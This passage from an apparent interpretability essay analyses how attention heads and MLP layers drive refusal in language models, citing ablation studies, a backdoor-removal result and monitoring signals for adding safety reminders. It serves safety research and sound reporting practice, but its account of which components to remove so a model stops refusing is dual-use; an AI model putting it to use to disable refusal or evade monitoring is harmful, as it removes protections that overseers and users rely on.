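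*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) selected heads that attend strongly to the empty space left when a model skips its reasoning. Removing them lowered a probe's refusal score more than removing random heads did. Most of the influential heads were in the lower layers. Yin and colleagues found theirs in the deeper layers, but they were looking for heads that suppress refusal rather than support it.

None of these head-level results settles how much refusal depends on MLP layers. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, examined 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They compared the logits of refusal words with those of compliance words before and after each layer added its output. They then subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful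 ones.

MLP layers contributed more to refusal words than attention layers did in all 18 post-trained models. In six reasoning models with reasoning switched off, the median contribution was 13.94 for MLPs and −1.47 for attention. To check the output measure, the researchers repeated the analysis with 16 unrelated sets of words. After post-training, the MLPs' contribution to refusal words was 4.2 times their contribution to a typical unrelated set.

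These contributions add up to the total change in the refusal score, as the efficiency axiom requires. But unlike a Shapley value, each contribution is measured in only one context, with all earlier layers present and no later ones.

Attention affects refusal largely through the MLPs, although on these numbers alone it seems to contribute nothing. When Weng and colleagues changed the outputs of early attention layers, the final refusal score shifted. Resetting later MLP layers to their original outputs removed much of that shift, and substantially more than resetting later attention layers did. An analyst who credits only the layer that writes the refusal signal would miss this indirect effect, and so would one who studies heads without MLPs.

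This is the clearest case here of a decomposition changing a safety-relevant conclusion. No published study appears to compare several interaction indices on the same refusal, sycophancy, bias or deception output, and none of the studies cited here tests deception. The reversal between AB and CD therefore remains hypothetical, while the effects of the output measure and the type of component have at least some support from real models.

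### When a direct test is enough

An engineer who plans to remove certain heads can find out what will happen without an interaction score by removing them, running the model on new prompts and counting the refusals. The count reflects every interaction among the removed heads, of any order, in the context that matters.

Yu and colleagues studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Ablating a set of components with a reported sparsity of 0.42% reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.4%, while the model kept more than 99% of its general performance. An interaction score for pairs of components would add little to that result.

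The argument is weaker when nobody has yet chosen the intervention. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Testing every pair on a large set of prompts would take a lot of compute, and testing every triple is impractical. An interaction score can help decide which sets to test first, but it is only worth using if it leads to harmful combinations faster than a simpler ranking does. The results for JuntaLearner suggest that the gain may be small.

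Combined edits are a practical risk. Suppose either of two heads is enough to make a model refuse. One team removes the first head to save compute, another removes the second to reduce unnecessary refusals, and both edits pass their tests. The model stops refusing only when someone merges the two edits. Testing the merged model would catch the problem, but with a warning about the pair, the teams would know they need that test.

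The danger in monitoring is watching the wrong components. Weng and colleagues used internal signals to decide when to add a safety or helpfulness reminder to a request. Averaged over three kinds of error and eight models, the error rate was 38.1% with the attention signal alone, 35.0% with the MLP signal alone and 30.3% with both. This improvement doesn't prove an interaction, since two signals can carry different information without affecting each other.

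Certification is harder still because it may require a claim about untested edits. If any one of three heads is enough for refusal, the intact model will pass every test that ablates only one or two heads. A certificate based on those tests should state that it covers the removal of at most two heads, with the tested replacement values and prompts, because no interaction index can extend the guarantee to three.

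### A procedure for reporting pair scores

Researchers can make most of these disagreements visible by reporting more of what they measure.

1. **Fix the question before running the experiment.** State the behaviour, the components, the prompts and the decision that the result will inform, then choose the context and replacement value to suit that decision. For refusal, include harmless requests as well. Otherwise a component that makes the model refuse everything will look like a safety mechanism.

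2. **Report the range of pair differences over contexts.** Include the intact model, the model without any suspected backups, and random sets of other components. Give the smallest and largest pair difference, the share that are negative, and the way the contexts were chosen, since a sample can miss the extremes. If the sign changes, find out which components change it.

3. **Repeat the measurements with other replacement values and outputs.** With 20 contexts and two replacement values, a pair needs at most 160 runs per prompt. Extra logit-based measures cost almost nothing, but actual refusals or sycophantic answers require generating text, which takes longer. Publish the separate and joint effects along with any label such as "synergistic", so that readers can convert the result if they use another sign convention.

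4. **Predict a joint effect and test it on held-out prompts.** For pair differences measured in the intact model, the predicted damage from removing a set is the sum of the single effects minus the sum of the pair differences. Compare this with a prediction from the single effects alone, and then with the measured damage on prompts that played no part in the estimates.

The hypothetical refusal mechanism shows why the last step matters. Removing C, D or E alone causes 1.0 damage, and each of their three pairs has a pair difference of 1.0 in the intact model. The predicted damage from removing all three is therefore 3 − 3 = 0, but the actual damage is 1.0. An engineer who relied on the pair scores would wrongly conclude that removing all three was safe, even though every score is correct.
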